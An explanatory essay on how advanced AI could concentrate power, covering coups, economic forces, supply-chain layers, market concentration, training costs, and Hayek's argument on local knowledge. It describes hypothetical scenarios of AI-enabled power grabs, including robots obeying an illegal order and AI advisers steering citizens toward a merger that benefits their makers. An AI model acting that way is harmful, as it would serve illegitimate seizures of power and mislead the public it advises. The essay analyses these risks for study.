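# Decentralisation as a response to AI-enabled concentration of power, and whether it can coexist with large centralised actors

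## What decentralisation means and what it is meant to prevent

Decentralisation means dividing the ownership, operation or decision-making of a system among many parties that no single party can command. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), its supporters propose it as protection against concentration of power, where a small group makes the important decisions and others cannot check or replace it. They fear that a few companies, governments or individuals could reach that position by controlling the most advanced AI. Some want to distribute the technology itself widely, while others would leave the large companies in place and divide the authority over them.

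Power is already unequal. In 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet by Hadshar's count, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6%. Hadshar worries that power could become far more concentrated than this.

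### Why AI could concentrate power

Rulers and owners have always needed other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and a working population, and that this need spreads power through society. AI systems that could do all of those jobs and were loyal to one person would end that need.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, makes the same argument. A plainly illegitimate act becomes difficult or impossible when enough people refuse to go along with it. Anthropic therefore wants the model to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have required, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks. This safeguard lasts only as long as the people who control the model's training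 want to keep it.

Sixty troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, one of several such cases that 80,000 Hours cites. A small part of the army can carry out a coup if the rest stays out of the way and officials and workers then carry on under the new rulers. Replacing these soldiers, officials and workers with machines would remove their chance to resist the coup or refuse to work for its leaders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that this would take AI much more capable than the systems of the time, and that armies and ministries would also have to adopt it. Adoption depends on political choices as much as on technical progress.

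Hadshar argues that automation would first concentrate the power to get things done, and that power over other people might follow. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a small group with a large AI workforce might one day manage a project of that size. Philosophers draw a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Thomas Hobbes defined power as a person's present means to obtain some future good, while for the political scientist Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Some theorists treat power over people as one capacity among others, and some think the two concepts are fundamentally different.

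A technology can increase what everybody is able to do and still make some people more dependent on others. A clinic with a good AI system can treat more patients, but if the supplier can switch the system off, the supplier has gained power over the clinic. This is true even if the supplier never switches it off, since power in Steven Lukes's later account is a potential that its holder may never use. Iris Marion Young argued that power is a relation between people, rather than something they possess in larger or smaller amounts. On her view, giving more people copies of a tool does not necessarily spread power, because some of them may still depend on others.

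Hadshar describes three routes from the power to get things done to extreme political power:

- **Power grabs.** Someone uses AI to take control of an existing institution. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar imagine an army that, amid rising tension with a rival country, buys robots to replace its soldiers and is under pressure to deploy them quickly. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first. Some of the robots then carry out an illegal order.
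- **Economic forces.** These need no plot. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and contented people work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would weaken, though elections might continue.
- **Interference with what people can know.** In a scenario that Hadshar invents, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger between two AI companies. Most of the advisers run on models from those same two companies, and they argue persuasively that the merger serves the national interest.

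The routes can reinforce one another, since wealth buys political influence and a confused public is slower to resist. These are all forecasts, and Hadshar calls the economic scenarios "quite speculative" and the third route the least studied. AI developers may stay close enough that none gains a lasting lead, and the people who hold power today, including voters, will defend it. Some forms of concentration might also lower other risks, such as the misuse of biological weapons.

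Decentralisation works better against some of the three routes than others. If an army buys its AI from several independent suppliers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, a person with secret access to one supplier's systems controls only part of the force. But a thousand small firms that automated all work would weaken a government's dependence on its workers for tax revenue as much as one large firm would, unless ownership of those firms were also widely spread.

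### How people build and run an AI model

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters or weights. In training, computers pass huge quantities of text or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where each FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

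After training, the developer or someone else can run the model, which engineers call inference. Each question to a chatbot requires a new round of arithmetic with the finished weights. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but a popular service produces answers for a vast number of people.

Both activities use compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025. That is enough electricity for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. OpenAI used about half of its compute that year for research and training, and the other half to run its products.

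Most people use frontier models through a company's service, which runs on computers the company owns or rents. The company can record or refuse their requests, and it can change or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. But a copy of the weights does not include the data, compute or research staff used to produce them, so its holder can keep using the current model but may still have to wait for somebody else to train the next one.

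### Where control can sit

A party can have power over AI at any of several layers of production, and may be strong at one layer but weak at another. Most of the organisations in the table come from *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), which charts the links between the organisations that contribute to AI.

| Layer | Examples of who holds it | What the holder can do |
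|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, TSMC, ASML | Ration or refuse supply |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Set prices, end a customer's access |
| Training | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Decide what a model can do and what it refuses |
| Model weights | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open | Copy, modify or withhold the model |
| Running the model | The developer, a cloud company, or a user with enough hardware | Record, filter or cut off requests |
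| Data | Suppliers such as Scale AI and Mercor | Withhold material, influence what a model learns |
| Rules | Legislatures, regulators, standards bodies | Permit, forbid, inspect |

The links between the layers matter as much as the layers themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Hardware ownership has become more concentrated, with five companies holding 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) observes that data providers also influence later stages of the chain, whether or not they work on the models themselves.

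Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares concentration across the layers using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Use of frontier models scores about 1,150, equivalent to nearly nine equal firms, and cloud computing scores 1,410, or about seven. Both are below 1,800, the level at which American authorities call a market highly concentrated.

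The figures are much higher for the physical inputs. High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, scores 4,174. Advanced chip packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100 because one firm does close to 90% of the work. A single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market scores 10,000, the maximum.

An index of market shares measures power only indirectly, and Akimitsu cites economists who warn against treating it as a direct measure. The index is a better guide to power where buyers have no substitute. Akimitsu also finds that a higher price for one of these inputs barely changes the cost of the finished product, since the input is a small part of that cost. The danger to a buyer is losing the supply altogether. A proposal that spreads models among thousands of users may therefore leave all of them dependent on the same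 few chip suppliers.

A large number of participants does not prove that control is dispersed. Cen and colleagues found about 9,700 organisations in some 13,000 public documents, but they still describe resources and control as concentrated at the top of the chain. Their map is densest around the large model developers, where their searches began, and it leaves out private deals.

### Three things people call decentralisation

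People use "decentralisation" to mean spreading machines across many places, ownership among many parties, or decisions among those parties. A system can have one of these without the others.

Decentralised training uses computers that belong to many independent parties. A company that trains a single model across its own twelve data centres in twelve countries is doing multi-site training. If a fire destroys one site, the other eleven can take over the work, but one board can still change the prices, exclude a customer or shut down the service everywhere at once.

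Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, drew much the same distinction in a 2017 essay that the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE) reprinted as *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*. Architectural decentralisation concerns how many computers make up a system and how many can fail before it stops. Political decentralisation concerns how many people or organisations ultimately control those computers. His example of a system that is architecturally but not politically decentralised is the content delivery network, which serves web pages from many machines controlled by one company. He adds a third sense, logical decentralisation, which concerns whether both halves of a system would keep working if it were cut in two, with users and providers on each side.

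Ownership can also be widely spread while decision-making is not. A company may have a million shareholders and one founder whose shares carry most of the votes. The reverse also happens. Buterin's example is a parliament, which meets in one building whose caretakers gain no real say over the laws. Even when ownership and votes are both spread among many separate parties, those parties may act together. Buterin asked how independent Bitcoin's miners, the operators who process its transactions, could be when people with about 90% of the network's mining power had appeared together at one conference.

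Mark Nottingham, who writes internet standards, defines centralisation by control alone. *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) says a function of the internet is centralised when one entity or a small group can exclusively "observe, capture, control, or extract rent from" it. On this definition, the company with twelve data centres is centralised if its customers have no alternative, and much less so if they can easily switch. Nottingham also warns that attempts to decentralise one part of a system often just move the centralisation to another, such as its governance or the software that everybody runs.

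Spreading machines across many locations protects against fires and power cuts but not against the machines' owner, and all three routes to concentrated power depend on owners and decision-makers. Spreading control more widely can also protect against coercion. Buterin argues that a threat that would sway one person holding $50 million would have to reach ten people at the same time if ten people held the money. This is the old check of needing many people to cooperate, and it also fails if the ten collude.

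### Three degrees of coexistence

Very large AI companies and powerful states already exist, so any decentralised system will have to coexist with them. "Coexistence" can mean three things, and the sections below assess each case against all three.

Survival means that the smaller system keeps enough users, money and people to continue operating, perhaps in a part of the market that the large actor does not want. A system can survive for decades while depending on a large actor's tolerance.

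Independence means that the smaller system can run without the large actor's consent. We can test this by imagining that the large actor withdraws everything it supplies. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers passes the test on the day the developer stops publishing models. It may fail some years later, when the chips wear out or the model is too outdated to be useful. Independence therefore has to be judged separately for each layer, such as chips and models, and over a stated period.

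Restraint means the smaller system limits what the large actor can do. Customers restrain a company's prices if they can leave, and a court restrains a government if officials obey its orders. The hospital has secured its own freedom of action, but it does not restrain the developer, which can still sell a stronger model to an army.

An institution can sometimes restrain a company without being independent of it. For example, a regulator may have the legal authority to block an AI company's merger while its staff rely on that company's models to analyse the case. However, the company could weaken that authority by withdrawing the models or biasing their advice, and the regulator might not notice the bias.

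## Why capital and computing power favour large organisations

A company has to pay to train an AI model before it can earn anything from it. Training costs the same whether ten people use the model or a billion do, so a company with more customers spends less on training per customer. Large organisations also find it easier to obtain chips, borrow money and reach users. These advantages help to explain why so few companies develop frontier models, but they do not mean that only one can survive.

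### Fixed and marginal costs

Economists call a cost that stays the same however much a company sells a fixed cost. The cost of supplying one more unit is the marginal cost. For an AI model, training is the main fixed cost, and the marginal cost is the computing that each new answer needs. If training costs F, each unit costs c to supply and the company sells q units, the average cost of a unit is:

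F/q + c

Suppose that training costs $2 billion and that supplying a million tokens costs $1. (Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes.) With a million tokens as the unit, the average cost falls steeply as sales grow:

| Units sold | Training cost per unit | Supply cost per unit | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | $20.00 | $1.00 | $21.00 |
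| 1 billion | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 5 billion | $0.40 | $1.00 | $1.40 |
| 10 billion | $0.20 | $1.00 | $1.20 |

In this invented market, the seller of 10 billion units can charge $1.50 a unit and make $3 billion after paying for training. At the same price, the seller of 100 million units loses $1.95 billion. A company with half the leader's sales pays only 20 cents more per unit, which it might make up for with better service. Scale therefore gives a company a decisive advantage over very small competitors, but a much smaller one over other large companies.

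The same arithmetic gives the number of companies a market can support. At $1.50, each unit contributes 50 cents towards training, so a company has to sell 4 billion units to recover its $2 billion training cost. Demand of 10 billion units would support two such companies, and 50 billion would support twelve. In general the limit is Q(p − c)/F, where Q is total demand and p is the price. The limit rises with demand and falls as training becomes more expensive. A price war also lowers it, since at $1.10 a unit each company would have to sell 20 billion units to break even.

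One model can serve many markets, and revenue from all of them pays for the same training, which adds to the advantage of large organisations. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, give the example of a model that plans holidays and also checks computer code for errors.

Training costs have risen quickly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, reports that the hardware and energy cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity.

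Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, projects that a frontier training run will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, while the cost of reproducing the previous generation's abilities falls towards $5 million. If that is right, small organisations will find it increasingly hard to compete at the frontier, even as it becomes easier for them to match the previous generation of models.

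### Scaling laws

Developers pay these sums because larger training runs have reliably produced better models. Researchers have trained models with different amounts of compute and compared how badly each one predicts the next piece of a text. The results follow a pattern called a scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

L = kC^(−a)

Here L is the prediction error, C is the compute, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If a is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute reduces the error by 11%, and a hundred times as much reduces it by 21%. Halving the error takes about a million times as much. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, because each further improvement takes more compute than the one before.

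Diminishing returns have not stopped the spending, partly because, as Korinek and Vipra point out, scaling laws make the result of an investment more predictable. A company deciding whether to spend a billion dollars on a training run can estimate beforehand how good the model will be, which is unusual in research, though it still has to guess what customers will pay.

A small reduction in error can also be worth a lot of money. If a task has twenty steps that must all go right, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes the task 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it completes the task 67% of the time. A modest technical gain might therefore turn an unreliable product into a useful one. The scaling law does not give these figures directly, because it describes prediction error on text rather than success at each step.

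Meanwhile, each dollar spent on computing buys more, because chips improve and researchers find training methods that get better results from the same amount of computation. In a talk that Markus' Academy summarised in *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), Korinek estimated that effective computing power, which counts both kinds of progress, was growing tenfold a year. Korinek and Vipra use an estimate that spending on compute for frontier systems was growing only about threefold a year.

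Developers also spend because their rivals do. Korinek and Vipra count seven updates that OpenAI released in the 20 months after it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Several came shortly after another company's model took first place in a public ranking. A developer that decided the next improvement was too expensive would risk losing its customers to one that paid for it.

Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. The highest estimate was about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The seven models with the highest estimates all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so other companies may have trained models with as much compute.

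Growth at this rate cannot continue indefinitely. Korinek and Vipra note that no industry can keep growing faster than the whole economy, though they add that advanced AI might speed up the economy's growth too.

For supporters of decentralisation, scaling laws reverse a helpful trend towards smaller, cheaper computers. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, recalls that Californian hobbyists of the 1970s hoped such computers would free people from the large machines of companies such as IBM, and that their movement led to the personal computer. AI systems have instead become bigger and more expensive. The essay accepts that more compute brings more intelligence, but argues that who will control it remains a choice for people, institutions and legislators.

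### Other advantages of size

Money alone does not guarantee a supply of chips. Marciniak (2026) observes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that the cost of frontier AI favours firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance. For example, the chip designer Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031, according to *Meet the father of Claude*, a profile of Anthropic by the investment firm InterCapital. Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use its computers.

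Google and SpaceX both develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Either side can end the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic depends on a rival's willingness to keep serving it.

Long commitments are also risky for the buyer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but its compute obligations remain. A large company can survive a bad year under such contracts. A small one might go bankrupt, so suppliers may refuse to sign with it or demand payment in advance.

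A firm with steady profits from advertising or software can borrow at a lower interest rate than one whose only product is an AI model. If the first pays 5% and the second 12%, the difference on a $10 billion loan is $700 million a year. Some developers have also tried to keep investors away from their competitors. Korinek and Vipra report that in October 2024 OpenAI asked the investors in its latest funding round, including Nvidia, not to fund its rivals.

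The value of user data is more disputed. The older argument is that a popular product collects more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that this effect has mattered much less since late 2024, when developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the solutions that work. Progress now depends more on how many good practice problems engineers can build than on how many customers the company has.

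Large companies may still have an advantage in data, because they can pay for it. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's programs for collecting web pages. A new company therefore has to buy or do without material that early developers gathered freely. Creating practice problems also requires expensive engineers. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers prefer employers with enough compute to work on the most advanced models.

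A company that already has a billion users can give them a new AI product overnight. *Concentrating Intelligence* estimates that at the end of 2023 Microsoft took 30% of the world's spending on generative AI, mostly by selling products that ran on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own products took 39% and Google DeepMind took 7%. Microsoft owed its share to its existing business customers. Marciniak adds that once a customer has adapted its data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier, moving to another becomes expensive, even if the other supplier's model is better.

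All of these advantages bring in revenue, which pays for the next model. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI) that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a company with Anthropic's 2023 compute budget could pay for about four days of Anthropic's computing. This feedback can widen a lead, but Anthropic was itself a newcomer, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees.

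### Who owns the computers and who pays for them

Hyperscalers, the companies that operate the largest data centres, own the most AI hardware. The five American ones, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, account for 71% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google has the largest share, about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022. Three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed.

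Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply of this hardware at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half. In principle, universities, small companies and public bodies could use the rest, but they would mostly have to rent it from the same few companies, which own most of it.

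Nvidia is by far the largest seller among chip designers. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Nvidia relies on a few buyers. Four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. Some of those buyers now design competing chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which works with Google to make Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in one quarter.

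Large buyers can restrain Nvidia in a way that small ones can't. Google can threaten to use its own chips if Nvidia raises its prices, but a university has to pay the higher price or wait.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are, in that order, the three largest sellers of cloud capacity (computing that customers rent over the internet). Parekh (2026) reports in *‘The Gang’s All Here’ in AI* that Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier. Customers seem to have some choice of supplier, based on Akimitsu's figure for the cloud market.

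Ownership is also uneven between countries. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The total is growing so fast that buyers must keep increasing their purchases to maintain their share. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a cooperative or a small country that bought the same amount every quarter would see its share of new purchases fall by 60% in a year.

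Growth on this scale needs enormous outside funding. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares when it went public in November 2026, the largest such offering on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). That sum would buy 16 to 27 clusters of 100,000 chips. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, November 2026).

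*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of the country's economic output in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

Reuters reported that the Bank of England called AI finance "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular because suppliers invest in their own customers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. The two developers spend much of the money they raise on these suppliers' chips and data centres.

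### Why there are several frontier developers

A monopoly has one seller and an oligopoly has a few. A natural monopoly exists when one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. In the invented example above, one seller would always be cheaper than two, because society would pay for training once instead of twice. But if customers bought 50 billion units, a second training run would add only 4 cents to the average cost, and competition could easily save customers more than that.

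Vipra and Korinek predicted in a 2023 paper that the market for the most advanced models would be highly concentrated. At the time, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By the time they revised the paper in November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and people who compared the top two models' answers preferred the leader's only about 55% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra now described fierce competition, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models. They still thought economies of scale might concentrate the market later.

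Later figures support both halves of that judgement. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition among companies that sell access to language models, found that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. This is equivalent to moving from about two equal-sized firms to nearly five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek went from nothing to 13% within 18 months.

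The four largest firms still held 81%. The study classifies the 2026 market as "moderately concentrated", but its score is above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu's score for the use of frontier models is much lower, at about 1,150, so measured concentration depends heavily on how an analyst defines the market and counts the shares.

Goldstein and Salib go further than Korinek and Vipra and deny that the industry is heading for monopoly. They argue that training costs matter only relative to the size of the market. A model like GPT-5 may have cost $1 billion to train and $5 billion a year to run, but OpenAI expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. They also expect imitators to keep catching up cheaply, because the cost of training a model of a given quality halves about every eight months. If the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in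 the nineteenth century, they write, the first railway company would soon have faced competitors.

The figure of $1 billion probably understates what it costs to compete. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, of which about half, or $8 billion, went to research and training. Most of the research compute is used for experiments that never become products. A developer has to pay again for every new generation, so F is a recurring cost of staying at the frontier rather than a one-time cost like building a factory. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading developers lose money and attribute this to investment in growth. A company that stopped investing might be profitable until its imitators caught up.

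Even so, several companies have been able to pay. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI's compute use at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million, Anthropic's at 1.19 million, that of Meta's AI laboratory at 1.0 million and SpaceX's at 0.62 million. The largest had less than three times as much as the smallest. Because of diminishing returns, a threefold difference in compute produces a much smaller difference in quality, changing the prediction error by only about 5% if the exponent is 0.05, as assumed earlier.

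The owners of data centres also have a reason to support more than one developer. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that cloud companies profit from AI most quickly through demand for computing. Amazon and Google both gain when Anthropic grows, because it rents computing power from both. Goldstein and Salib treat large technology companies' investments in AI developers as normal and point out that no such company controls OpenAI or Anthropic outright. But they deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, and Marciniak warns that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

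Some economists think a degree of concentration is useful. Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, rejects the idea that large firms stifle innovation. Goldstein and Salib similarly argue that profits reward companies for taking risks and can pay for better products. They advise governments against price controls and other antimonopoly measures for now.

These arguments concern prices and quality, but a market can offer low prices and good products and still concentrate power. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly and very thin profit margins but are still "immensely powerful". Competition among five companies can keep prices down, but it does not restrain them where their interests agree, such as in resisting a law that would limit them all. It also does not give an outsider a way to join them.

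### What a financial bust could do

If customers spend less on AI than lenders and shareholders expect, some of these companies will be unable to pay their debts. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings Institution, 2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a bust like those of the American railroads could strengthen dominant firms by letting them absorb their rivals, unless regulators act first.

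A guest Derek Thompson interviewed about the railroads cites the great crashes of 1873, the early 1880s and the 1890s, and says most of the busts began with a railroad depression. After the crash of 1893, J. P. Morgan and other bankers reorganised many bankrupt lines into a few large systems, which left the surviving tracks and trains under the control of fewer people.

An AI bust could follow a similar course. A developer whose only business is AI would run out of money first, as investors withdrew and payments for its computers fell due. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could keep paying their bills with income from shopping, office software or advertising. They could then buy the failing developer, or just its staff and equipment, at a low price. The AI Now Institute likewise argues that large technology firms stand to gain from data centre construction even if the AI boom fails.

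*Power Couple?* (2026), a theoretical study of AI and energy investment, gives the argument some formal support. In one version of its model, two developers choose how capable to make their systems and then set their prices. If investment in the market falls far enough, the remaining revenue can support only one developer. The formula for the number of firms gives the same result, because a fall in demand reduces Q while training costs stay the same.

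Large companies have already absorbed smaller ones without a crash. Korinek and Vipra report that in March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI in exchange for a licensing deal worth $650 million. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. These deals gave the buyers much of what a merger would have, though they drew attention from competition authorities. Baer and Wheeler argue in *Too little, too late* that such authorities usually act too late and that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets.

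The dominant firms are themselves deeply exposed to a collapse in demand, which weakens Wheeler's prediction. They own the data centres, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent. In October 2026, Amazon reported negative free cash flow of $42.4 billion, meaning it spent that much more on its operations and investments than it took in. According to Parekh, investors cut Google's market value by about half a trillion dollars in the same week because of its spending. If demand collapsed, renters with short notice periods could leave, and the owners would be left with empty data centres and the debt. Amazon would have more time than most to recover, because its cloud business made an operating profit of about $18 billion in the quarter.

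A government might also rescue some of the losers. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by Scherer for the Open Markets Institute, argues that it should refuse. Refusing could reduce concentration, because a rescue would preserve the companies that had grown large enough to demand one. But it could also increase concentration if regulators let the strongest survivors buy up the rest.

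Cheap equipment could help newcomers after a crash. Marciniak notes that much of the infrastructure from the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s remained valuable after share prices fell. But chips lose value much faster than railway lines or buried cables, so newcomers would have to buy them soon after the crash, when money was scarce. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits would probably spread less widely than after earlier booms, because today's infrastructure owners are better placed to keep them. It suggests that open-weight models might be the useful assets left behind this time. Their weights do not wear out, but users would still need computers to run them, and might have to rent those from the companies that survived.

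## Whether AI removes the advantage of local knowledge

Large organisations have cheaper capital and better access to chips, but the people who run them are far from most of what they manage. A shopkeeper learns well before head office that the road outside will close on Friday. Economists have long treated this kind of knowledge as a main reason to leave decisions to many separate people. AI could weaken that reason by collecting what those people know and using it in one place.

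### Hayek's argument

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a well-informed planning board could direct a whole economy. Lange's board would set prices and correct them by trial and error as shortages or surpluses appeared. Friedrich Hayek replied in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that the board could never have the facts it needed.

Hayek wrote that the facts needed to find the best use of resources exist only as incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge held by separate people. If one mind had them all, the problem would be a matter of pure logic. He had in mind knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a machine that stands idle part of the week or a steamer about to sail half empty. A panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but it could not keep up with circumstances that change every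 day. Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to the centre either, because they have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for a particular decision.

Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and thousands of users use less of it, though few of them know why.

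This argument is about efficiency, so it gives even someone who trusts the planner completely a reason to decentralise. If AI invalidates it, people who want to spread power for political reasons may have to accept a less productive economy. Hayek was writing about planning whole economies, but he called monopoly a halfway house to central planning, and distance from local facts is a problem for large companies too.

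### Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what remains of Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that people do. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run one café in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés, or each manager owns the one she runs.

The parties first agree who will own what. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then produce something and bargain over the proceeds. Each party shares the benefit of its effort with the others, who don't share the work, so all three tend to put in too little. Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can keep trading if the bargaining fails, so she can hold out for a larger share.

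Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula in game theory. It gives each party the average of what it adds when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the parties could join. The two managers cannot work together without headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she can make alone. This happens in three of the six possible orders. In one order she joins straight after headquarters, before the other manager, and in the remaining two she joins last. Her reward for a little extra effort is therefore half of what it would add if she worked alone, plus a sixth of what it would add if she worked only with headquarters, plus a third of what it would add if all three worked together.

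Let v be the value of that extra effort when the manager works with headquarters and they have only her café. If headquarters can direct both cafés, the same effort adds λv, where λ (lambda) is at least 1 and measures the gain from joint direction. If the manager has her café but works without headquarters, her effort adds αv, where α (alpha) is between 0 and 1 and measures how much she can achieve alone.

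If headquarters owns both cafés, a manager on her own has nothing to work with, so her incentive is λv/6 plus the term for the whole group. If she owns her café, her incentive is v/6 + αv/2 plus the same group term. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when:

λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2

Multiplying both sides by six gives:

λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive to invest when it owns the cafés. So if the condition holds, all three parties invest more under central ownership and the chain creates more value.

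Suppose that λ is 1.5, meaning that joint direction makes effort 50% more productive. If α is 0.1, the threshold is 1.3 and central ownership does better. If α is 0.5, the threshold rises to 2.5 and the condition fails, because managers would work harder as owners. Central ownership might still be better in that case, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and headquarters' own extra effort might outweigh the loss of managers' effort.

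The quantity α measures what a manager can do if headquarters withdraws, which is close to what independence means for a smaller system beside a large one. When α is low, the efficient arrangement takes away even the little independence the manager had.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's assumption. Each café is now useless without local knowledge that only its manager has and that she cannot transfer. Headquarters and one manager can never operate more than one café between them, even if headquarters owns both, so λ no longer affects the comparison. Headquarters has the same incentive whoever owns the cafés, while each manager's incentive is larger by αv/2 if she owns hers. Local ownership therefore does better, however large the gain from joint direction is.

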